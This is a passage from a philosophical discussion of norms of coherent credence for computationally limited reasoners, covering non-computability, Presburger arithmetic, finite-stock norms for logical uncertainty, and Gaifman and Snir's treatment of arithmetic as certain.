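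Jennifer Carr defended ideals of this type in 2022. According to Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, one of her arguments is that theories for limited reasoners have to decide which limitations excuse a person. These theories usually excuse a poor memory but not a tendency to trust unreliable rules of thumb, and Carr thinks this distinction rests only on convention. Thorstad replied that it depends on a person's cognitive architecture, the features of her mind that stay fixed over time. These features include the capacity of her working memory but not what she has in mind today.

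Lopez-Wild proposes a position between the two, on which a norm doesn't apply to real reasoners if no program can meet it. This standard is the same for everyone, since it doesn't depend on how much memory or time a particular person has. It wouldn't require Nora to have coherent credences in all arithmetical sentences.

The proposal depends on the principle that people ought to do only what they can, and Carr rejects this principle for ideals. Rejecting it seems right when we assess credences, which can fall short through no fault of the person who has them, but less plausible when we criticize the person. Lopez-Wild objects that, if coherence is the only standard, a careful planner and someone who consults horoscopes are both simply irrational. A defender of this standard can answer that one is closer to coherence than the other. But coherence allows many credences in a sentence that the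 axioms leave open, so the defender has to either specify a coherent state to measure from or use the nearest one. The planner also can't use the measurement, since no program can compute a coherent state for her to compare her credences with.

The defender can also point out that the proof assumes credences in all arithmetical sentences and needs both addition and multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a mechanical method for deciding every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. A program can therefore have coherent credences in all of those sentences by giving 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones.

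The non-computability proof also doesn't apply to Nora's original question. A program can calculate any digit of π, so it can have coherent credences in every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". Nora didn't reach the right answer because she had only an hour. A theory that makes allowances only for the limits of computability would still require her to be certain of the digit, since computability is defined without any limit on time or paper.

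Nobody has credences in infinitely many sentences, and for any finite set of sentences some program has coherent credences. That program might just be a stored table of the right answers, which doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know them. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a more useful version, based on work with Paul Christiano and others. A mathematician with a finite memory considers only a limited stock of sentences. Her credences must add up properly within the stock, and she must have the same credence in two equivalent sentences if she can prove them equivalent using only sentences in the stock. If the lines of a long calculation of a digit of π are not in her stock, she may have credence 0.1 in each possible value of that digit.

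This is a synchronic norm that a program can meet, and it resembles Good's and Hacking's proposals for limited reasoners. Whether credences satisfy it depends on the stock, so a person could make her credences acceptable by forgetting a few lines of a proof. The norm also does not determine many credences. Hahn would like a reasoner who learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true to have credence of about 0.9 in each one, unless she has other information about it. Demski's proposed method for choosing coherent credences fails this test because it first gives short sentences credences of about 0.5, and only later takes into account that nearly all the remaining sentences have to be true.

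Another way to restrict the language is to treat the truths of arithmetic as certain, as Gaifman and Marc Snir did in 1982. They required only that a formula of arithmetic be able to define a person's credences about simple empirical claims, such as whether the fiftieth swan is white. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic. Scientists state their hypotheses in mathematics and are often unsure what those hypotheses imply. Einstein had to calculate what general relativity implied about Mercury's orbit, and a theory that treats all mathematics as certain from the start can't describe what he learned.
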